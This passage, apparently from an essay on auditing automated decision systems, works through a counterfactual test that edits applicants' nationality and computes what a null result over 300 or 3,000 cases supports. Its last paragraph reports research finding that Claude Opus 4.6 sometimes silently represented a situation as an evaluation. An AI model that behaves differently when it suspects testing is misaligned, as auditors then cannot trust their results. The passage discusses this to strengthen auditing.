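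The remaining option is to edit the inputs that the readable step omits, as an auditor would edit the unselected words of a review. Suppose the auditor changes the nationality on 300 randomly chosen applications and no decision changes. If the true share of affected applications is $p$, the probability of that result is $(1-p)^{300}$, which falls below 5 percent once $p$ reaches about 1 percent. The test therefore supports the claim that nationality affects fewer than about 1 percent of decisions, which could still be nearly 1,000 people in a system that handles 100,000 applications. To lower the limit to 0.1 percent, the auditor would need to edit about 3,000 applications and find no changed decisions.

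This calculation assumes that the system behaves the same way in the test as in use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes represented a situation as an evaluation without mentioning it in its output, and these signs were rarer with more realistic inputs. Šekrst and Geld reply that the signs might only reflect artificial-looking prompts. Either way, the auditor's test applications should be hard to tell apart from real ones.
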